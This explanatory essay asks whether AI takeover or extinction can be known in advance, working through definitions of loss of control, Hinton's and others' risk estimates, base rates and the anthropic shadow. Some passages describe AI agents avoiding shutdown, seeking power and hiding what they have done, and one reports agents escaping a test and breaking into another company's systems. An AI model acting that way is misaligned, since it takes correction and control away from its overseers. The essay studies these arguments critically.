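# Can We Know Whether AI Will Take Control from Humanity This Century? Reasoning under Deep Uncertainty about Extinction Risk

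## What exactly is being asked, and what would count as knowing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines able to do mental work, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. In the 1950s and 1960s, the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good each raised the possibility that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Rapid recent progress has revived the concern. Some leading researchers now think that AI could take power from humanity, or even kill everyone, within this century, while others find such outcomes implausible. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues report both views in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

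People often treat the risk from AI as one question with one number for an answer. That number, called p(doom), is a person's degree of belief that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, however that person defines one. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several such numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that specifies neither an outcome nor a date. Amodei isn't necessarily the more pessimistic of the two, since he may have answered a broader question.

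### Four outcomes that "doom" runs together

Here, loss of control means a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that shape what happens to them. Official definitions vary widely. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, including any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Chatbots already do this, so we have already lost control of AI if the bill is read literally, while whether we will lose it in Bengio's sense remains wide open. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared these definitions and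 found no agreed meaning. They propose grading cases by severity and persistence, from deviations that are easy to contain up to "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent.

An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. A program that copies itself onto rented computers and evades every attempt to delete it is out of control, but this isn't a takeover if the program controls little else.

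Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost, for good, any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this could happen while people go on living, perhaps in comfort. It could come about through a takeover, or slowly and without any seizure of power, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). AI systems use resources more efficiently than people do, so economic pressure shifts resources towards them. People command a shrinking share of the economy, and markets stop making the costly goods that only people need. By then the economy may be too complex for anyone to regulate. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable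 goals and reliably achieve them, which enough disruption could destroy, leaving nobody in charge.

Extinction is the death of all humans. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it needs its own argument, because people live across the planet in very different conditions, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention and adaptation would fail and why nobody would survive. People could also cause extinction without an AI takeover, by using a weapon that AI helped them design.

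Existential catastrophe is the umbrella term for extinction and any permanent collapse or disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies a disaster that strikes a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic, but not as existential if humanity can eventually recover.

An invented example shows how much a forecaster's probabilities for loss of control, AI takeover and extinction can differ. Suppose the forecaster considers 100 equally likely futures for the rest of the century. In 25 of them, people lose control of AI. In 8 of those 25, they regain it at great cost; in 5, they gradually and permanently lose their influence without a takeover; and in 12, AI takes over permanently. Of the 12 takeovers, 3 end in extinction and 9 leave people alive but powerless. In one of the other 75 futures, people keep control of their AI systems and use them to make a disease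 that kills everyone.

| Outcome by 2100 | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 25 |
| AI takeover | 12 |
| Permanent disempowerment, with people still alive | 14 |
| Extinction | 4 |
| Existential catastrophe of either kind | 18 |

This forecaster could honestly answer 4%, 12%, 14%, 18% or 25% to a loosely worded question about doom. The one-in-four ratio of extinctions to takeovers comes from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which also puts the expected share of living people who die in a takeover at about half. Its argument is that keeping humans alive would take a tiny fraction of a dominant AI's resources, so even a very weak motive to spare them might be enough. That is a guess about the motives of systems nobody has built, and the notes present it as speculative.

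People with low estimates split the question too. *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to a book that treats catastrophe as nearly certain, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and adds about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Quoting only the 2.6% would leave out roughly three quarters of the risk it estimates.

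### Why control is in question at all

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can usually find the line at fault. Developers instead train a modern AI model, using an automatic procedure that gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on a vast collection of examples and tasks. Nobody writes the rules the model ends up following, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which of the two the agent had learned. A system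 is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

A misplaced goal matters more once the system can act. Companies now build models into agents, which take a task, plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser.

The short argument that an agent might resist control goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an efficient goal-directed system would tend to pursue four sub-goals whatever its main goal: to become more efficient, to protect its goal from changes, to gain resources and to avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win. Even without any fear of death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off mid-game, because it cannot win if it isn't running. Bostrom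 called the general pattern instrumental convergence and paired it with the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial or harmful aim. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, because such a system might gain resources and avoid shutdown even against determined opposition.

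Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a gap in this argument. Power may help an agent reach its goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI will take over must therefore show that AI agents will lack such restraints. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that instrumental convergence implies resistance to shutdown only with substantial further assumptions.

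The missing premise may be the way companies train agents. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In his *personal statement on joining the openai board*, he says that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this possibility is more than theoretical. Thorstad is more hopeful about language models because he thinks they understand morality well. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question shows only that a model can state what people value. The dispute is about whether it would act on those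 values when it could get a large reward for violating them. The short argument gives us reason to investigate the possibility of takeover, but not a way to estimate its probability.

### Why the date matters

"By 2030", "within ten years", "by 2100" and "ever" are four different questions. Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the annual risk were a constant *h*, the risk over *n* years would be 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years. His 15% is higher, so he must expect the annual risk to rise after the first year.

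These numbers don't determine the risk for the whole century. A steady risk of 4% a year until 2100 would add up to about 95%. But if the danger lies mostly in a short transition, after which humanity has either lost control or learned to keep it, the risk by 2100 might be little higher than the risk by 2035. People who agree about the next three years can therefore disagree almost completely about the century.

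Whether an event falls within the century also depends on the outcome chosen. Redwood Research counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of all humans within 300 years, so a takeover in 2090 could lead to an extinction well after the century ends. Some estimates are also conditional. The one-in-four figure for extinction assumes that a takeover has already happened, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's 10%, which doesn't assume a takeover.

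### Credences, base rates and ignorance

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Anyone can have a credence about anything, with or without good grounds. Christiano acknowledges that his figures express his subjective beliefs and that he has no model that would give precise or stable estimates.

Forecasters usually try to put a credence on firmer ground by starting from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a reference class of similar past cases. A car insurer does this when it looks up how often drivers of a certain age have accidents. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried the same for superhuman AI and found that the result depended heavily on the choice of class. If AI resembles a newly arrived and more intelligent species, the base rate is the share of other species that such arrivals have wiped out,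 which ran as high as 67% in his data. If it belongs with other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovae, the highest figure was 0.056%. Across all his classes and methods, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff offers these estimates as rough starting points for later adjustment.

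Evidence then raises or lowers a credence. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 10% and sees evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true should move to 25%. Evidence that is equally probable either way should not change anyone's credence, however alarming or soothing it sounds.

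A probability can reflect randomness or ignorance. Before a coin toss, a 50% chance of heads reflects randomness. Once the coin has landed but is still covered, the result is fixed, and the 50% reflects only ignorance. Better information removes ignorance but not randomness. Much of the doubt about AI is ignorance. For example, whether a given training method produces systems that accept correction is a fact about the method, even if nobody knows it yet. Other parts of the question depend on accidents and on decisions people haven't made yet.

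Two economists drew a related distinction in 1921. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, and used "uncertainty" for situations so singular that there is no known proportion of outcomes to rely on. A champagne maker faces risk, because he cannot say which bottles will burst but knows roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes compared an urn holding equal numbers of black and white balls with one holding them in an unknown ratio. He wrote that the probability of drawing white is one half for both, but that the evidence for it has more weight with the known urn. He also held that some probabilities have no numerical value. In 1937 he wrote that nobody could calculate a probability for a European war or for the price of copper twenty years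 ahead.

Deep uncertainty extends this idea to cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, how they come about or how probable they are. AI takeover fits on every count, because experts dispute whether it is possible, which combination of abilities it would take, and how likely it is. Some theorists respond by replacing the single probability with two numbers: Belief, which measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and Plausibility, which measures how far the evidence fails to rule it out.

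### Three meanings of "knowing"

Knowing whether AI will take control could mean being certain, as astronomers are about the next solar eclipse. That would require something close to a proof that a takeover must happen or that it cannot.

Knowing could also mean having a well-founded probability. Weather forecasters cannot be sure whether it will rain tomorrow, but when good forecasters give a 30% chance, it rains about 30% of the time, and anyone can check this. A comparable figure for AI would need a reference class that most experts accept, a model that has passed tests, or forecasters with a good record on similar questions. By his own account, Christiano's 15% is a credence without that kind of backing.

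Knowing could also mean knowing enough to choose an action, which often takes much less. A person who smells gas opens the window without first estimating the chance of an explosion. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty. Redwood Research holds that people should act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. This is also why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, can consistently hold that nobody knows whether AI will take over and that the chance is too large to ignore.

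How much we need to know before acting depends on what the action costs. Suppose a precaution would reliably prevent a harm a thousand times as large as its cost. If we simply compare average costs, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm is above 0.1%. Someone who can say only that the probability is between 1% and 50% therefore knows enough to take it. If the precaution cost a hundred times as much, the threshold would be 10%, which is inside that range, so the same person would not know enough to decide.

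## Why does Geoffrey Hinton say that nobody knows?

Since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton has repeatedly given numerical estimates of the danger from AI, usually while insisting that nobody can calculate it. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning with neural networks. He told The Spectator Australia that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to human survival but now saw a significant chance of it. He resigned from Google in 2023. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that he couldn't talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business as long as the company paid him.

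### One number for several questions

Hinton's first figure was about 10%, for unspecified catastrophic consequences. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his public statements, dates it to 2023. In December 2024, an interviewer on the BBC's *Today* programme asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He said not really, and gave 10% to 20%. When the former British chancellor Sajid Javid remarked that the figure was going up, Hinton said that if it had changed at all, it had gone up.

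In 2025 he gave the same range for a different outcome. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes Hinton's interview with CBS, in which he said the probability that AI becomes much smarter than people and takes control from them was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". He then narrowed it to 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". That year the podcast host Steven Bartlett asked him to choose between two friends with confident, opposite views, one of whom expected AI to wipe everyone out. "I simply don't know," Hinton answered in the transcript published by The Singju Post. He added that he often said 10% to 20% for AI wiping us out, but that this was "just gut".

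The most widely heard version came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". NDTV Profit reported that he believed neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views.

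On the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he would put the chance "that AI could kill all humans", perhaps in the next ten years, above 10%. According to NDTV, he answered that such a risk was extremely hard to estimate because humanity had never faced a similar situation. He said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. He thought 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. When Derbyshire repeated the 10% figure, he said yes.

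Hinton had been asked about somebody else's estimate and had declined to call it unreasonable. Within weeks, the Chinese account listed "higher than 10%" as his own estimate for the coming decade. Derbyshire's wording was also ambiguous. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill all humans might mean a 10% chance that AI will be able to do it, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

He went back to the wider range that autumn. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), which reports on an interview *The Guardian* published on 13 October, puts his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity "in the coming decades" at 10% to 20%. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports that in November he told the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* that humanity's chance of survival was 80% to 90%, which implies the same risk.

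In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an *El País* article of 21 October, Alpañés (2026) quotes him in the headline as seeing a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us", a figure he had called very foolish six weeks earlier. He may have been answering a narrower question, or somebody may have misheard him. He gave 10% to 20% in interviews before and after the article, so the headline is poor evidence that he changed his mind.

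Hinton gives nearly the same number across these interviews, although the outcome varies between a takeover, the death of everyone and an unspecified catastrophe, and the period is a decade, several decades or unstated. A measured probability would change with the outcome and the period. A risk that stayed at 10% per decade, for example, would reach 27% after three decades and about 54% by 2100. Hinton could reconcile his answers by holding that nearly all the danger lies in the next ten years and that nearly every takeover would end in extinction. He does seem to believe something like the second part, since he told *Die Presse* that if people lose control of a superintelligence, "we're history". But it is simpler to take him at his word that the figure is a gut feeling, which isn't tied to a particular period.

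### What the number is for

Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes more of the *Guardian* interview, in which Hinton denied predicting that AI would wipe out humanity. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said. He compared the situation to a bus that you wouldn't get on if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing.

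At a press event in Vienna in October, Hinton said that some people deny the danger and put the chance of extinction at zero, some prophets of doom put it at 99%, and "reasonable people like me" see a significant chance. According to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he explained that he uses the figure to convey that people should take the possibility seriously, but also that humanity will probably be fine if it does the right thing. So the number partly depends on what people do. In the CBS interview, he said that a takeover was more likely if companies went on treating AI mainly as a source of profit. He told Bartlett that he didn't go higher because people still make these systems, they are ingenious, and with enough research they might find a way to build AI that never wants to harm them.

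The bus comparison conveys well how large 10% is when lives are at stake. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because a passenger can refuse to board and lose almost nothing. Hinton doesn't think humanity can refuse AI so easily. In a lecture in Tenerife in October, he said that getting rid of AI was not an option because it offers too many benefits, as Magdaleno (2026) reported for the Spanish news agency EFE in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*.

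### From no precedent to "above 1% and below 99%"

Hinton's first reason for saying that nobody knows is that people have never created beings that might soon be smarter than they are, so there is no record of how this turns out. In Tenerife he said it was much more than possible that, within the next decade, AI systems would be able to do practically any intellectual task far better than humans.

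Hinton finds little comfort in the nearest comparison. According to Fortune (2025), a mother with her baby is the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In other cases, the more intelligent being seems to prevail. He told the Tenerife audience that humans consider themselves more intelligent than chickens and so don't grant chickens any rights.

Hinton also explains how humanity could lose control without anyone intending it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes an interview with *The Atlantic* in which Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Even so, he said, a system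 much smarter than us would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is the instrumental convergence argument again, and it has the same gap that Thorstad found.

In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton says that perhaps people will manage to keep AI benevolent even when it is smarter than they are, then adds, "But maybe not." He has an argument that points towards danger but hasn't shown that the danger is unavoidable, so he won't put the probability near 0% or 100%.

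Hinton's two best-known analogies support less than they appear to. In the CBS interview he compared humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless very sure that it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. The comparison puts the burden of proof in the right place, because the owner needs a reason for confidence and the cub's cuteness isn't one. But we worry about tiger cubs because we know what adult tigers are like, and nobody has seen a grown superintelligence. The analogy relies on the kind of record that Hinton says is missing for AI.

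Hinton uses the mother and baby to describe a good outcome. He wants developers to build AI with something like a maternal instinct, so deep that a system able to rewrite its own code wouldn't want to remove it. A mother may wish she could sleep through the crying, he says, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Yet a baby can't correct, restrain or switch off its mother, and depends on her caring. So even in Hinton's good outcome, humanity loses control and is safe because AI cares about it. His 10% to 20% therefore makes more sense as the chance that AI ends up in charge and doesn't care about us. It can't be his estimate of losing control in the broad sense, which includes the good outcome.

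The single example is weak support in any case. Less able people often direct abler ones in companies, armies and governments. Hinton could reply that these differences in ability are tiny compared with the one he expects between people and AI, and that laws and mutual dependence hold such arrangements together. Either way, the argument depends on how far comparisons between minds of roughly similar power, or between species, apply to machines that people design, and neither side can look that up.

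### Can nobody know, and 1% still be foolish?

Hinton's *Newsnight* answer seems contradictory. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, how can he tell that 10% is reasonable and 1% is foolish?

Part of the answer is that "estimate" can mean either a well-founded probability, which comes from a track record or a tested model, or a credence, which is a person's degree of belief. Hinton denies that anyone has the first, but he doesn't deny that people have credences. They can criticise each other's credences without being able to calculate the right one. If a stranger hands you a sealed box and you say you are 99% sure it doesn't contain a book, I can fairly ask how you know, even though I have no idea what's in the box.

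Hinton objects to a credence of 1% because it means being 99% confident that AI will spare humanity, and such confidence needs evidence. To get down to 1%, someone who starts at 10% would need evidence that is 11 times as probable if AI will spare humanity as if it won't. Hinton thinks nobody has evidence that strong about a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

But this depends on where a person starts. Freitas-Groff's comparison with threats such as asteroids gave a base rate of at most 0.056%. Someone who accepts that starting point would need evidence 18 times as probable if AI is deadly as if it isn't to reach 1%, and almost 200 times as probable to reach 10%. That person could also say that nobody has evidence so strong, and by the same reasoning would end up with a probability far below Hinton's. So ignorance alone doesn't justify "very foolish". That judgment is right if the arrival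 of something smarter than humans belongs in a class of its own, or with cases where a more capable species displaced others.

The lower limit has a similar problem. Hinton told CBS that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on a probability above 1% and below 99%. But he also describes deniers who put it at zero and prophets of doom who put it at 99%, so some people don't agree. He can still claim that both camps are asserting knowledge and should explain where they got it.

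Hinton's position is coherent as long as he and others treat the 10% as a credence rather than a finding. He has mostly been careful about this. In August 2026, before the exchange with Derbyshire, he told CNN that there wasn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities and that estimates like his amounted to a wild guess.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, combines the same two attitudes more cautiously. He has warned publicly that AI might outsmart people and stage a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he led, presents both sides of the dispute and still makes the case for preparing. Its list of the points on which experts differ conveys less alarm than a gut estimate, but it is more useful to a reader who wants to find out more, because researchers can investigate each point. On the day the *Guardian* interview appeared, Hinton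 and Bengio signed a letter with about 400 scientists asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking. The body would also record containment failures, which would start to build the track record that is missing now.

### How the public heard it

After Coxon's resignation, Axios explained that inside an AI company, "a 10% p(doom)" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders heard something closer to a safety report. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to prevent it. People reasonably asked why anyone would keep building such a technology.

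Others doubted the speakers' motives. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people thought Hubinger's post was a calculated attempt to make its products sound powerful. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports the investor Michael Burry's suggestion that either AI development had slowed and its leaders needed an excuse, or the companies were talking up their valuations before going public. The first explanation is hard to believe because AI made very large advances in autonomy and hacking that year. The second could explain some statements by executives, but it doesn't explain Coxon's very well, since he resigned and publicly called his employer irresponsible. His resignation is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about extinction.

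President Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

### Jensen Huang's objections

The most prominent reply came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips companies use to train many of the most advanced AI models. He had already dismissed the warnings as irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. On Ezra Klein's podcast in late September, he responded to Hinton by name. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Klein had asked about a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing "societal collapse", which is yet another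 outcome.

Huang said that the figure had no basis in science or research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he told Klein. He is right, and Hinton had conceded the point on CNN a month earlier. The objection matters because a Nobel laureate's 10% sounds like the product of a calculation, but no method produced it, so nobody can check or correct it. Someone who accepts the objection should stop citing Hinton's 10% as evidence, but shouldn't replace it with a lower number, which would have no better basis.

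Huang has nevertheless put the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at 0%. In an interview reported by NDTV Profit, Hinton replied that his own figure of 10% to 20% was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. According to Geo News (2026), he also told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. Even if zero is unjustified, the two men disagree less than it seems, because Huang was talking about the next four years and Hinton usually talks about decades. A person could consistently think that extinction by 2030 is almost impossible and that extinction by 2060 has a 15% chance. Huang's estimate does contradict Coxon, who gave the end of the decade as his date.

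"All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said of Hinton, and he called the record of those who predict doom "literally horrible". In his best-known failed prediction, Hinton said in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading medical scans within about five years, as he recalls in the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). Radiologists were still reading scans ten years later.

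Hinton's mistaken radiology forecast bears on only part of the question. It had a definite date and combined a claim about what AI would be able to do with a claim about how soon a profession would change. Someone who got that wrong may also be too quick to expect upheaval elsewhere, so it's sensible to be suspicious of Hinton's dates, including his year for Congress and his decade for superintelligence. But the mistake is little evidence about whether a much smarter system would accept human control, which doesn't depend on how fast hospitals adopt software.

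Hinton has also underestimated the pace of AI, telling CBS in 2025 that it had developed even faster than he expected. In the *Guardian* interview he pointed out that a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said, referring to an incident in July 2026 when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face. One failure and one success are too few to judge his forecasting, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

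Huang also thinks the warnings do harm. He called them "hurtful" and said they might scare young people away from college by convincing them that AI will take the jobs they would be studying for. He has also suggested that some of the talk serves to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Frightening people does harm, and someone who gives a number on television should consider how an anxious student will hear it. But that harm has no bearing on whether a warning is true, since an accurate flood warning would frighten people as much as a false one. Huang himself said in the same conversation that laboratories that lack control over their AI shouldn't release it.

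Hinton told NDTV in response that people like Huang have "a large financial interest in not slowing down the progress of AI", because Huang wants to sell more chips. In remarks quoted in the Chinese account, he said more generally that nobody can assess the risk scientifically, so everyone relies on intuition, and that people's intuitions tend to agree with their financial interests.

Suppose that the head of a chip company would dismiss the danger whether or not it was real. His dismissal would then be equally probable in both cases, which gives it a likelihood ratio of one, so hearing it shouldn't raise or lower anybody's credence in the danger. The same goes for an AI company that would advertise the power of its products whatever the truth. Hinton's charge is a reason to give Huang's confidence little weight as testimony. It doesn't weaken Huang's argument that 10% lacks a scientific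 basis, because that argument would be just as good if it came from someone with no financial interest in AI.

Hinton has since made a testable forecast. He expects an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, according to Infobae's *Quizás nos hubiera convenido no haberla desarrollado nunca* (2026). By this he means something like an AI-enabled attack on electricity generation that causes a large blackout, or a failure that shuts down the financial system for a week. If nothing like this happens, he will have been wrong about another date. If it does, his judgement about near-term accidents will deserve more trust, but it will be much weaker evidence about a takeover, since he says people could recover from such an accident.

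## What stands in the way of knowing in advance?

Hinton says that nobody knows because nothing like this has happened before. Other writers add that survivors may misread their own history, that nobody can foresee the moves of a smarter opponent, and that a theorem in computer science seems to imply that programs can't be checked for safety. They also point out that forecasts can change the events they describe and that people have a poor record of predicting technology. Some of these obstacles are much weaker than they sound.

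### Does survival tell us anything?

No species can find its own extinction in its historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record therefore makes the world look safer than it is. In their simplest model, there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and people have a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. Across 20 such planets, we would expect ten to have no eruption, one to have an eruption and survivors, and nine to have an eruption that kills everyone. Only one of the 11 planets with people still alive would have an eruption in its past, so the survivors would see a rate of 1 in 11 when the true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

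The deadlier a catastrophe is, the more estimates based on history understate its risk. For an event nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in such estimates. They use this to challenge a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays with far more energy than collider particles have struck the Earth for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. They point out that people would find the Earth intact however unlikely its survival was.

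Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 1 in 11 but rejects the conclusion because it leaves out the fact that people are alive. People would probably be dead by now if eruptions were that common, so their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.

Suppose that people have lived through eleven periods and find exactly one eruption in the record. If *P* is the chance of an eruption in each period and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the probability of this history is 11 × *P* × (1 − *P*)¹⁰ × *Q*. This probability is about 72 times as high when *P* is 1 in 11 as when *P* is 1 in 2. *Q* cancels in that comparison, so the survivors should believe the rate they see, however deadly eruptions are.

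Thomas adds a thought experiment about Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jill would exist whatever Earth's volcanoes did, so she can clearly treat Earth's volcanic record like a series of coin tosses. Jack knows everything relevant that she knows, including the record. The only difference is that he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

The shadow argument is appealing because it resembles ordinary survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. But if he had picked ten young people on that diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. The shadow argument assumes that our survival is like the first case, and Thomas argues that this assumption needs to be justified.

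Some disagreement remains about the anthropic shadow. In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked through a two-planet example in which observers start with a 50% credence in the more dangerous of two hypotheses. For those who survive the first period, that credence falls to 38.5% under one standard rule for reasoning about which observer you are, and to 35.7% under another. He thought the rule behind the higher figure was unreasonable and doubted that any sizeable shadow was real. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the effect and thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

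Thomas has the better argument, but the dispute hardly matters here, because our record of survival is irrelevant to AI risk, biased or not. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that we can generally learn little about man-made hazards from deep history. Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence, and the AI systems we have survived so far weren't capable of taking over, so we would have survived them whether or not later ones turn out to be deadly.

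A popular reply to the warnings is that every earlier prediction of the end of the world has failed. By Thomas's reasoning, those failures do count against the people who made the predictions and the methods they used, and it is wrong to dismiss them on the grounds that a living audience could never find anything else. The failures count against warnings about AI only as far as those warnings rely on similar methods.

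### Foreseeing the win without the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the rejection letter from his editor, John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much smarter character would do without being that smart. The same goes for predicting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves.

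We can still predict some things. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea more precise. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a machine called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You expect the same from both machines on any single turn. But you expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it, because you know Deep Blue picks its moves to win.

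Such predictions require knowing what someone wants and whether they are able to get it. Yudkowsky has to know where his friend wants to go and that his friend can drive well enough to get there. We know both things about Kasparov, since the rules of chess define winning and his past games show his strength, but we know neither about a future AI. The coin experiment showed that researchers can't infer a system's goal from its training scores, and nobody has measured how well any system would do in a struggle against humanity.

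The rules of chess also limit what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. There is no agreed list of the actions an AI could take in the real world. At the other extreme, people already know the best play in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, so greater intelligence brings no advantage and no surprises.

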